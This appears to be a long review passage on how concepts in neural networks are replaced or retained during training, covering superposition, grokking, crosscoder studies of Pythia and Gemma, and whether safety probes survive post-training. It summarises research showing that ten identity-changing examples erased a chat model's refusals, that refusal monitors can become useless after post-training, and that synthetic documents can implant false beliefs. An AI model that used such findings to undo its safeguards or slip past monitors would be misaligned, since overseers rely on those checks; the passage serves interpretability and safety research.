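Demski explains the theory in *Condensation* by imagining an information desk. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and a clerk has to fetch every notebook whose label matches any of them. The aim is to make the pile as small as possible. Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics each need six pages of their own, plus the same four pages on differential equations.

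| Arrangement | One question | Both questions |
|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 16 pages | 16 pages |
| Two notebooks, each with its own copy of the shared pages | 10 | 20 |
| Three notebooks, with the shared pages in one of them | 10 | 16 |

Three notebooks are best because the clerk never fetches anything irrelevant or fetches the same thing twice. Eisenstat calls an arrangement *perfect* if the pile fetched for any set of questions contains no more information than the answers. He proved that two perfect arrangements for the same questions match. According to *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, each concept in one arrangement, together with the more general concepts above it, is a function of its counterpart in the other. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result.

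Condensation covers a whole hierarchy of concepts, but it requires both the old and the new model to be well organised. Natural latents place strict conditions only on the old concept, and the new latent just has to mediate. Condensation has the same difficulty with noise, because in a perfect arrangement each latent must be computable from any single answer that it affects. Eisenstat's theorem for imperfect arrangements deals with this by allowing some of a concept's information to end up in neighbouring concepts.

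Demski points out that the latents may contain information that isn't in the original variables, so a new concept needn't be definable in terms of the old ones. In that case, the new concept expands what the learner can express instead of just abbreviating old concepts.

### Finding the translation

A proof that a translation exists doesn't provide an efficient way to compute it. In the exact case, the theorem implies one method, which is to have the new model generate an observation that fits the new latent's value, then apply *f*₁ to that observation to recover the old concept. Every such observation gives the same answer. But this method requires a model that can generate observations and somebody who knows which part of it is the mediator, and neither is easy to get with a large neural network.

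The guarantee can also be empty in practice, because a network that keeps its whole input in memory mediates trivially, as Bob did when he used the left end of the tank to explain the right. The old concept is then computable from the network's internal state only because it was computable from the raw input.

Finding good latents is a different problem from translating between two existing ones, and it can be hard even with a complete table of probabilities. *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (2026) proves that calculating the size of the simplest mediator is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Approximations are possible, and *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (2023) describes a neural network that uses samples to estimate the information two sources share and separate it from what is unique to each.

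As of July 2026, the theory had not been tested directly on trained networks. According to the 2026 calculations, as two views of an object become less alike, the best shared concept will lose features one at a time instead of gradually becoming vaguer. The proposed test is to look for this pattern in the representations that neural networks learn.

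## Replacement and accumulation while a neural network is trained

Training adjusts a neural network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The weights start out random, and each training step changes them slightly to reduce the network's error on the latest examples. This procedure does not protect concepts the network has already learned, but they can survive if there is room for new ones beside them and nothing in the training pushes them out.

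### Room for more concepts than dimensions

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A list of 4,096 activations can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A *feature* is a direction in this space that corresponds to a concept, such as "plural noun". The further the activations extend in that direction, the more strongly the concept is active.

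In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can all be at right angles to one another. In *superposition*, a layer holds more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. The overlap of two arrows of length 1 is their dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. It is 0 for arrows at right angles and 1 for identical arrows. For two random arrows in this layer, it typically differs from 0 by about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

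A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction. Suppose 40 other features are active, each with a size of 1. Each raises or lowers the reading by about 0.016, and since these errors partly cancel, the total error is typically √(40/4096), or about 0.1. The reading is therefore close to 1 if the feature is active and close to 0 if it isn't, and a cutoff at 0.5 is rarely wrong.

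This leaves room for many features. A set of 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions has about five billion pairs, but on average fewer than one pair overlaps by more than 0.1. The number of features that can be active at once is more limited. With 400 others active, the error in reading a feature grows to about 0.31, and a cutoff at 0.5 would mistake about 5% of the absent features for present ones. A network can keep a rarely active concept without adding much noise.

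Trained networks don't place their features at random. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks trained to compress a list of inputs into fewer numbers and then restore the list. In the simplest case, two inputs share one number, which the first raises and the second lowers. The network sets negative results to zero, so it can restore either input when only that one is active. If both are active, they cancel out and the network loses both.

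The toy models also give a measure of how much room a feature takes up, its *dimensionality*:

*Dᵢ* = ‖*Wᵢ*‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵᵢ* · *Wⱼ*)²,

where *Wᵢ* is the feature's arrow, *Ŵᵢ* is the same arrow scaled to length 1, and the sum includes every feature. Two inputs that share one number get half a dimension each. When the network packs its features efficiently, their dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions.

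A network can fit more features if each is active less often, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains. In the toy models of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a network that is too narrow for its data represents only some features, even though all are equally important. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that trained toy networks operate close to their full capacity. In such a network, a new feature has to take space from the old ones.

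### Losing old answers while learning new ones

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described a more drastic kind of loss, which they called *catastrophic interference*. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it lost the first skill as it learned the second. Researchers have since reported similar losses in image classifiers, systems that learn from rewards, and large language models.

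A network can lose old answers in this way even if it has plenty of room. Suppose its output is the dot product of its weights with an input of length 1. If the output for a new input *b* is too low by *e*, training can correct it by adding *e* × *b* to the weights. This also changes the output for an old input *a* by *e* times the dot product of *a* and *b*. The old output changes half as much as the new one if that dot product is 0.5, and hardly changes if it is 0.016.

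Some set of weights gives the right answer for both inputs unless the two lie along the same line, and training that alternates between them will find those weights. The network loses the old answer because it is trained only on the new one. Pretraining mixes all kinds of text, so it should overwrite old answers less than training on one subject after another does.

### Skills that seem lost and come back

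A network that stops giving an old answer hasn't necessarily lost the information behind it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) repeated an experiment on a Llama 2 chat model. The model at first refused every harmful request in a standard test, but it refused none after ten passes through ten examples designed to change its identity. The researchers found it implausible that so little training could erase the effect of perhaps 100,000 safety examples.

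To restore the refusals, they trained the model on ten harmful requests that the original model had refused. Brief retraining like this can restore a lost skill, which suggests that much of the skill was still there. However, the retraining examples also demonstrate the skill, so the model could have learned it anew from them. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the retrained model with one that had never had safety training.

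Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, avoided this problem by studying a skill that returned without any old examples. They trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, until it could recall all the facts. They then trained it only on biographies of new people. If the answers about the new people overlapped with those of both old sets, recall of A and B declined slowly. If they overlapped only with B's, recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training continued, and later declined again.

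The researchers explained this with a much smaller network that links *keys* (the people) to answers. Each key is

*kᵢ* = √α μ + √(1 − α) *eᵢ*,

where the arrow μ is common to all keys, *eᵢ* is a random arrow for one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Any two keys overlap by about α. The possible answers fall into two halves, one for A and one for B, and the new answers all come from B's half.

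Because the keys overlap, each step that pushes a new fact towards B's half also pushes the facts in A that way. Suppose that, for a question about A, the network scores the right answer 5, the next-best answer in A's half 3, and the best answer in B's half 2. If training adds 4 to every answer in B's half, the best answer there wins with 6, but the right answer is still first within A's half. Palit and colleagues found that this was true of most facts in A even when recall was at its lowest.

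The recovery depends on *normalisation*, a step that rescales the network's internal numbers to a fixed overall size. When the common push becomes large, normalisation shrinks everything else, including what distinguishes one fact from another. This helps at first, because the network's individual predictions about the new people are wrong. Once the network has learned the correct ones, the push weakens them, so further training reverses the push and the network recovers the facts in A. Without normalisation, the small network never recovered them.

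Training also makes small changes to individual facts that add up to the final decline. The collapse therefore occurs mostly because the model fails to use facts it still retains, while the later decline occurs because it loses the facts themselves. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common push from the language model trained on biographies, the collapse disappeared, which supports this explanation. In a model pretrained on ordinary text, they restored old facts by removing a single direction from each change to the weights.

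### A memorised table that training removes

Nanda and colleagues reported one of the clearest cases of replacement in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a small network to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which goes once around the clock and ends at 13. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the network soon got every training example right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. Much later, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

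The network had first memorised the training sums and had then learned a general method based on waves. For a frequency *w*, which is a multiple of 2π/113, it represents each number by a sine and a cosine and combines them with the identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

The network can then score every possible answer *c* as cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 for the right answer. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, so the network adds the scores from several frequencies to widen the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

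To see when this method formed, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the frequencies the method uses, and how well it did without them. Both measures improved steadily before the network began to succeed on new sums. On this basis they divided the training into three phases, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) lists as follows:

1. In *memorisation*, the network learns the training sums one by one.
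2. In *circuit formation*, the general method develops beside the memorised answers.
3. In *cleanup*, training removes the memorised answers.

The sudden improvement comes during cleanup. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the general method can't work well until the memorised answers are mostly gone, because they produce noise on unfamiliar sums. The old and new solutions coexist for a while, and the old one interferes with the new, much as childhood ideas seem to slow down adults' answers. In the network, though, the interference ends because training removes the old solution.

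The removal depends on *weight decay*, a form of regularisation that shrinks all the weights a little at each step. A weight keeps its size only if it continues to reduce the network's error. By the end of circuit formation, the network has two ways to get the training sums right, and memorising requires more total weight than the other method.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues developed this explanation in 2023 and used it to predict two new effects. Memorising needs larger weights with each extra training sum, while the general method needs weights of about the same size for any number of sums. If a network has learned the general method and training continues on few enough sums, memorising should need smaller weights, and the network should go back to it, which they called *ungrokking*. Near the number of sums where both methods need equally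 large weights, the network should generalise only partly (*semi-grokking*). Their experiments confirmed both predictions. Weight decay therefore favours whichever solution needs smaller weights for the training data, so it doesn't always replace a narrow solution with a more general one.

After cleanup, the network no longer stores the memorised answers, but it can still compute every one of them with the general method. It loses some information about which sums it was trained on, since it now gets the others right as well. The case is unusually clear partly because a single rule explains all the data. Few human concepts are redundant in this way, and someone who learns chemistry, for example, can't work out from it everything she knows about tables.

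### A strategy that fades but leaves a part behind

Language models can also learn from examples in a prompt without changing their weights, an ability called *in-context learning*. In 2023, researchers found that this ability can emerge during training and later disappear. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced this in a two-layer network to find out what replaces in-context learning.

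Each training example showed the network two pictures of handwritten characters with their labels, then a third picture to label. The third picture always showed the same character as one of the first two, though it could be a different drawing. There were 12,800 characters, and each kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore find the matching picture and copy its label, which is in-context learning. It could also store each character's label in its weights, then find that label in the example and copy it. Singh and colleagues call this second strategy *context-constrained in-weights learning*.

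They swapped the labels of the first two pictures to distinguish the two strategies. In-context learning then gives the swapped label, while the other strategy gives the original one. Early in training, the network's answers mostly followed the swapped labels, but by the end they followed the original ones. Between about 3 million and 20 million training examples, both strategies were present, and the balance gradually shifted away from in-context learning.

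The strategies shared the network's second layer. In in-context learning, the first layer passes information from each picture to the label after it, and the second layer uses this to pick the right label and copy it. The researchers took copies of the network from different stages of training and gave each one the second layer from the end of training. This barely changed the copies' behaviour, except for those from the very beginning. The second layer had kept its function while the first took on a new one, so part of the old strategy remained in its replacement, as with Haueis's patchwork concepts.

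This sharing also explains why in-context learning emerges at all, even though training later favours another strategy. In-context learning couldn't form quickly on its own in this network. But training was slowly building the second layer for the other strategy, and in-context learning could use that layer before the other strategy was complete.

In-context learning persisted when Singh and colleagues used the same drawing for the third picture and its match, so the replacement wasn't inevitable. The network's capacity hadn't changed, so in this case the data determined whether the older strategy survived. The experiment doesn't show that in-context learning will fade from large language models, whose training text differs greatly from sequences of labelled characters.

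### Following features with a crosscoder

In the small networks, researchers could compare two known solutions, but a language model may have many thousands of features, and nobody has a list of them. Researchers often look for these features with a *sparse autoencoder*, which learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of those directions. If they train a separate autoencoder for each *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved during training, the dictionaries differ in their contents and order, so it is hard to tell which entries correspond.

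A *crosscoder* avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints. For each token in a text, it works as follows:

1. It takes the activations from every checkpoint and combines them into a single list of feature strengths, *f*(*x*), most of which are zero.
2. It rebuilds the activations of each checkpoint θ as *Wᶿf*(*x*) + *bᶿ*. Each column of *Wᶿ* is the arrow for one feature at that checkpoint, and *bᶿ* is a constant.
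3. It adjusts its own weights to reduce the rebuilding error and a penalty on active features. The penalty depends on each feature's strength multiplied by the length of its arrow.

A crosscoder uses the same feature strengths for all checkpoints but gives each feature a separate vector for each checkpoint. If a concept is missing from a checkpoint, the crosscoder's loss is lowest when that checkpoint's vector for the concept is close to zero. Researchers can therefore compare the lengths of a feature's vectors across checkpoints to see when it appears or fades, and their directions to see whether it rotates.

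In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 of the many published checkpoints, from step 0 to the final step, 143,000. Their largest dictionary had 98,304 features.

The features fell into two main groups. Some existed before training, because a random network already responds differently to different tokens. These mostly carried information about single tokens, and they gradually faded. The others began to form mainly around step 1,000. Most of these lasted, judging by their presence in more than 60% of the checkpoints. The maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000 is about 66%, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before that step.

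The features' directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most features turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. They rotated more slowly after that, and at the end of training they still pointed partly the same way as they had just after the turn. A feature can therefore keep responding to the same text even though its direction has changed.

### Whether a surviving feature is still in use

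The length of a feature's arrow is evidence that a model has retained the feature, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the feature for a particular task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured both length and use in models with about a billion parameters. They estimated how much worse each checkpoint would be at choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are" if a feature were set to zero. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect.

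| Feature in Pythia-1B | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "Man", usually as a singular noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features tied to particular pieces of words tended to become less important, while more abstract ones became more important. The feature for "man" lost nearly all its influence and later regained much of it, so a concept can drop out of use without being permanently lost. The numbers are shares, so they don't show how large the effects were. Bayazit and colleagues also chose the features with the largest effects at each checkpoint, so their examples can't show what proportion of all features lost influence.

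Ge and colleagues saw similar changes in how a model processed sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers" rather than "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first. Three later features, which marked the phrase between the noun and the verb or the end of that phrase, then each in turn contributed most to predicting the right verb.

A model can also learn a feature before its output reflects it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the *readout*, the weights that turn the last layer's activations into a score for each possible next token. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a simple classifier could tell from the activations whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural almost every time, but the model's choice between verb forms was no better than chance. Testing only the output would have suggested that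 the model hadn't learned the distinction. In small models, making the readout learn faster closed the gap sooner.

### Different methods, different rates of survival

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, found much more feature loss than Ge and colleagues did. They trained separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched features that responded to the same tokens. In the 160-million-parameter model, 43% of the features with the broadest activity at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, but only 0.6% of those with the narrowest did. The figures for the 410-million-parameter model were 38% and 0.4%.

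He and colleagues used a crosscoder on the readout weights themselves and got different results for different models:

| Study | Models | How it follows a feature | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia, 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters | One dictionary for the activations of a middle layer | Most features that form during training last almost to the end |
| Stecher and colleagues | Pythia, 160 and 410 million | Separate dictionaries, matched by the tokens that activate each feature | About 40% of the broadest features survive from step 1,000, and almost none of the narrowest |
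| He and colleagues | Pythia, 160 million and 1 billion | One dictionary for the readout weights | Some features fade early, some persist and some appear late |
| He and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion | The same | Nearly all persist |
| He and colleagues | OLMo 2, 7 billion | The same | Most appear late |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the dictionaries. Stecher and colleagues counted a feature as surviving only if it matched in five comparisons in a row. A survival rate of 43% corresponds to about an 85% chance of a match each time, and 0.6% to a 36% chance. But some features fail to match even when the model hasn't changed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) changed only how many features a dictionary could use at once, and just half of the features in the largest dictionary reappeared. At that rate, only 3% of features would appear to survive five independent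 comparisons, even if the model had kept them all.

That calculation exaggerates the problem because a feature that matches once is more likely to match again, and the two studies defined a match differently. Still, a narrow feature is active on few of the sampled tokens, so chance differences can easily hide a match. The gap between broad and narrow features may therefore be partly a measurement artifact.

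A crosscoder can also make one concept look like several. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to repeated passages of text, but during different periods of training. A larger dictionary divided this concept among more features, although almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one of them active. The concept therefore looked less persistent, and more like a series of replacements, in larger dictionaries than in smaller ones. The larger dictionaries may have been picking up real refinements, because the three features responded to slightly different text.

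The share of features that fade early also depends on which checkpoints are included. He and colleagues classed 24% of the readout features in Pythia-1B as fading early, but only 0.02% when they left out the checkpoints before step 256. Nearly all the early loss depended on a period when the model had learned very little, so it would be misleading to count those features as learned concepts that the model later dropped.

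Finally, a feature that disappears from one layer may survive in another. Bayazit and colleagues studied only a middle layer, as Ge and colleagues did for most of their work. Ge and colleagues also examined the other layers of the smaller model and found that most features in the first two layers had existed since before training. If information about single tokens fades from the middle of a model, it may still be available near the input.

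A feature can persist without corresponding to a human concept. Stecher and colleagues identified 51 especially long-lived features in the smaller model and removed them all at once, which made its predictions much worse. Almost all of the decline came from 19 hard-to-interpret features, many of which responded to unreadable characters or fragments of text. Removing the other 32, which included features for words like "although" and "however", had almost no measurable effect.

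### What favours replacement and what favours accumulation

A solution is most likely to disappear if another one does the same job and there is pressure against keeping both. Redundancy isn't enough by itself, because without that pressure, weights that no longer affect the network's error can stay unchanged. Weight decay creates this pressure in networks trained on modular addition, and limited width can create it in a toy model of superposition.

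If weight decay removes a thousandth of each weight at every step, weights that no longer reduce the error have practically vanished after 10,000 steps. If it removes only a hundred-thousandth, they still have about a quarter of their size after 143,000 steps, the length of Pythia's training. A small experiment with strong decay can therefore show a complete replacement that would remain unfinished in a network with weaker decay.

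Old answers can also disappear when no better solution replaces them, as in catastrophic interference. This is most likely if the training data no longer include the old task and the new inputs overlap with the old ones. Keeping old examples in the training data prevents much of this loss, even if the network has no spare capacity.

Accumulation is more likely if the network is wide, few of its concepts are active at once, and the old concept still helps with some of the training data. Pretraining on human writing often meets the last condition, because a model can better predict what people wrote if it has their concepts, even superseded ones such as phlogiston.

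The crosscoder results are consistent with these conditions, but they don't establish that features persist because of capacity. Nearly all the readout features persisted in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and fewer did in the smaller ones, as we would expect if larger models had room to keep more features. But OLMo 2 is about the same size as the 6.9-billion-parameter model and gave a different result. Its design, training data and set of checkpoints also differed, and any of these could explain the result.

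Size may also affect which concepts a model learns at all. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) report in *The Birth of Knowledge* that features for particular subjects appear only after a certain amount of training and above a certain model size. A concept missing from a small model may therefore never have formed there. To measure how capacity affects retention, researchers would have to train models of several widths on the same data, confirm that each had learned a concept, and then check whether the narrower ones were more likely to lose it.

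## Whether concepts found in a model stay valid after further training

Suppose researchers find the direction in a language model's activations that corresponds to "this request is harmful", and they build a monitor that reads it. After the developer trains the model further, the monitor is useful only if the direction still means the same thing and still affects what the model does. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, depends on both conditions, because searching a model for its concepts again after every round of training would take a great deal of work.

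Either condition can fail without the other. The feature may move or change its meaning, so that the old *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read the concept from the activations, misreads it. Or the probe may still read the feature correctly while the model bases its decisions on a new concept that nobody has catalogued. The second failure is harder to notice because the probe still passes every accuracy check. Similarly, if a loan officer used to decide by an applicant's job and now decides by a credit score, she still knows everyone's job, but this no longer helps predict whom she will turn down.

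*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that the concepts in an AI's world model should have consistent formats that stay the same over time, because the planner and other parts all have to look them up. However, the parts only have to agree with one another at any given moment. If training changes a format and everything that reads it together, the network still works, and only an outside probe built for the old format fails. The argument also gives little indication of which concepts the planner will look up. By the essay's own account, the evidence from current models is mixed. After researchers edited one model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers about the Tower reflected the change, but its answers about Rome didn't mention the Tower.

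### Abilities that survive fine-tuning

The first detailed studies suggested that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's internal mechanisms in place. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) summarises two of them. Samyak Jain and colleagues (2023) found that, in models trained on simple synthetic tasks, fine-tuning added a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied how a language model tracks which thing has which attribute, such as which of several boxes holds an apple, and found that the same components performed this task after fine-tuning, but more strongly.

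Both results look like additions, but they concern narrow tasks. A wrapper could also plausibly cause the second failure, since the old ability can stay intact while the wrapper determines whether the model uses it.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared where factual knowledge is stored in models before and after post-training. *Base* models have only had pretraining, and *post-training* is the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They saved a model's activations on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", then ran the model on a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one piece of its activations with the saved piece. If this pushed the model's answer from "false" towards "true", that place in the network carried some of the relevant knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of these places before and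 after post-training had a correlation of about 0.98 or more on every set of statements.

They also moved activations between the two models. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but those moved the other way often failed. We would expect this from an ontology addition, in which the later model can still use the old representations but has also developed new ones that the earlier model can't use.

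Other research found larger losses. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* reports that most ways of fine-tuning the whole network for one task made models much worse at recognising concepts from other tasks, an effect it calls "concept forgetting". As with catastrophic interference, though, poor recognition may mean that the concept is gone or only that the model fails to use it.

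### Features that only seemed new

Researchers also use crosscoders to compare a base model with its chat version. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They showed that when a feature's decoder vector has zero length for the base model, the base model often has the concept already. Early users of crosscoders had assumed that such concepts were new.

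The trouble comes from the penalty that keeps most features inactive. For a feature of strength *f* with arrows *d*ᵇ in the base model and *d*ᶜ in the chat model, the standard penalty is

*f* (‖*d*ᵇ‖ + ‖*d*ᶜ‖).

If the concept is present but weak in the base model, shrinking *d*ᵇ to zero may lower the crosscoder's penalty by more than it raises the error. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two entries, one for each model. The penalty is still *f*‖*d*ᵇ‖ + *f*‖*d*ᶜ‖, so nothing discourages the split. Minder and colleagues found pairs of entries like this, with arrows pointing in exactly the same direction.

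To catch such cases, they found the multiple of the feature's chat arrow that best fits the base model's activations, did the same for the chat model, and divided the first multiple by the second. The ratio is close to 0 for a concept found only in the chat model and close to 1 for one equally present in both. They calculated it once for the part of the base activations that the crosscoder had rebuilt, to detect split entries, and once for the part it had missed, to detect shrunken arrows. Most of the 3,176 features that had seemed new failed at least one of these checks.

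Another type of crosscoder keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text instead of penalising the length of arrows. Most of the features it identified as new passed both checks. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Others respond to harmful requests or to false statements by the user.

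Minder and colleagues added these features to the base model's activations and let the chat model's later layers process the result. At the start of a reply, the half of the features with the most one-sided arrows closed 50% of the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own, while the other half closed 6%. So chat training does add something, though much less than the first crosscoders suggested. The same caution applies to crosscoders that follow features through pretraining, if they penalise the length of arrows.

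Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started to respond to different text. The difference matters for a monitor. If a feature for dangerous chemicals came to respond to any request the model should refuse, its old label would be wrong even though its direction hadn't changed.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that existing features change during further training. According to Tsatsos's summary, dictionaries made for base models described the activations of chat models only 7% to 8% worse, and the old features stayed relevant but responded in different patterns. Galichin and colleagues suggest that tracking how existing features drift may explain more than searching for entirely new ones.

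*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning (2026)* tracks this kind of drift by keeping the original model's dictionary fixed during fine-tuning. The paper argues that any change in the readings must therefore reflect a real change in the model. This is correct, but a simple rotation of the model's activations would also change the readings, even if every concept kept its meaning and influence.

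Researchers have given less attention to the features that fine-tuning weakens. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that training for reasoning repurposed features shared by the base and fine-tuned models and suppressed features found only in the base model. Suppression would be closer to an ontology shift. However, a crosscoder can mislabel a feature as "base-only" for the same reasons it can mislabel one as "chat-only".

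In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) built one dictionary of features for 13 checkpoints of a small model as it learned to solve maths problems through reinforcement learning. Only about ten features changed much. Features for arithmetic symbols and for breaks between steps became stronger, while features for the objects and units in a problem became weaker. Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5% to 19%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy measured without regard to format changed much less.

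They also took 29 problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model from before training solved all 29 at least once. So this training mostly changed how often the models used abilities they already had, although a longer run improved the reasoning somewhat. Because the dictionary's directions are fixed, a feature that rotated could look like one concept fading and another growing.

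### When an old probe still works

Tsatsos tested whether a probe trained on a model still works after that model is trained further. He trained probes on four base models to detect unsafe requests, using 450 prompts in which harmless requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", share alarming words with harmful ones. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat version of its base model and to a *distilled* version, made by training the base model on reasoning written by a stronger one.

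The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°. Tsatsos measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The probes' AUC was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models and changed by no more than 0.027 on any successor.

A probe can still work after this much rotation because its score is a dot product, which doesn't change with movement at right angles to the probe's direction. If the safe and unsafe prompts formed two equal round clouds and rotation by an angle θ were the only change, the probe would keep cos θ of the separation between them. For the distilled models, this predicts 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Directions unrelated to safety, such as one for whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by similar amounts. The angle was therefore a poor guide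 to whether a probe still worked.

The monitor could still get worse in practice, because AUC measures only the order of the scores and a monitor also needs a cutoff. On a second set of prompts, which sounded dangerous but were harmless, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. The probes were apparently responding in part to dangerous-sounding language. Tsatsos also didn't test whether the models' behaviour depended on the direction, so his results address only the first failure, not the second.

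Du, Li and colleagues tested influence as well as accuracy. They found a direction for whether a statement is true and another for refusing a request, in the base and the post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They then compared how well each version's directions worked in the post-trained model:

| Test in the post-trained model | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
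| Statements about cities classified correctly | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Success in reversing true/false answers about cities (1 is complete) | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Harmful requests still refused after removing the refusal direction (98% before) | 1% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused after adding the refusal direction (0% before) | 100% | 8% |

The old direction for truth passes both tests. The old direction for refusal has almost no influence and is very different from the new one. But the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so it may never have had much of a concept of refusal to lose. Either way, a refusal monitor made before post-training would be nearly useless afterward.

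Some training damages old truth probes. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) studied *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on generated documents, such as articles and reports, that treat a chosen claim as true. The documents also mentioned invented companies and products. Probes fitted before this training to distinguish real from fictional things fell from an AUC of 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B.

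The fall in Qwen may reflect a change in the model rather than a failure of the probes, because the model itself no longer separated fact from fiction. The probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%.

Llama's answers also became confused, as the gap between the probabilities it gave to real and made-up things fell from 78 points to 23, but the old probes hardly got worse. Perhaps the distinction was still readable but had less influence on the answers, which would be the second failure. The gap may also have narrowed without much change in the order of the scores, and AUC would not detect that.

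The order of training affects how well old probes work. When Nutter and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen on the documents and then added the resulting weight changes to the chat version, the old probes scored 0.75 instead of 0.65. The same documents can therefore do more or less damage to existing concepts, depending on how developers train on them.

### Implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a new belief removes the old one. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents for each. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. Another was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. These are mostly changes of belief, because the model needs no new concept of a cake or of gravity, but they still show what can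 happen to old knowledge when training contradicts it.

Several tests suggest that the new "facts" replaced the old ones. The models used the new ones when they wrote software for an oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. Most kept to them when told that they had just been trained on something false, and through four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Ordinary truth probes classified the implanted statement as true and the original one as false, except for the most absurd claims.

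Other tests suggest that the old and new concepts both survive. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The task determined which law prevailed, and Potvin thinks something similar happens with people's conceptions of falling objects. Another model, reasoning at length about cakes, mentioned that 350 °F was common advice but chose 450 °F.

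The probe results are weaker evidence of replacement than they look, because Slocum and colleagues could also reverse the probes' readings with a persuasive prompt alone. A prompt doesn't change any weights, so the original fact must still have been stored in the model. A reversed probe therefore indicates which fact the model is currently treating as true, and the model may still store the other one. Under pressure, prompted models often went back to the original fact, while models trained on the documents usually didn't. This difference is good evidence about which fact a model uses, but it doesn't establish whether the trained models still store the original.

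*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt? (2026)* trained a model on documents to accept whatever facts appear in a marked part of its prompt. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting, but they gave way more easily under repeated challenges than beliefs trained directly into the weights.

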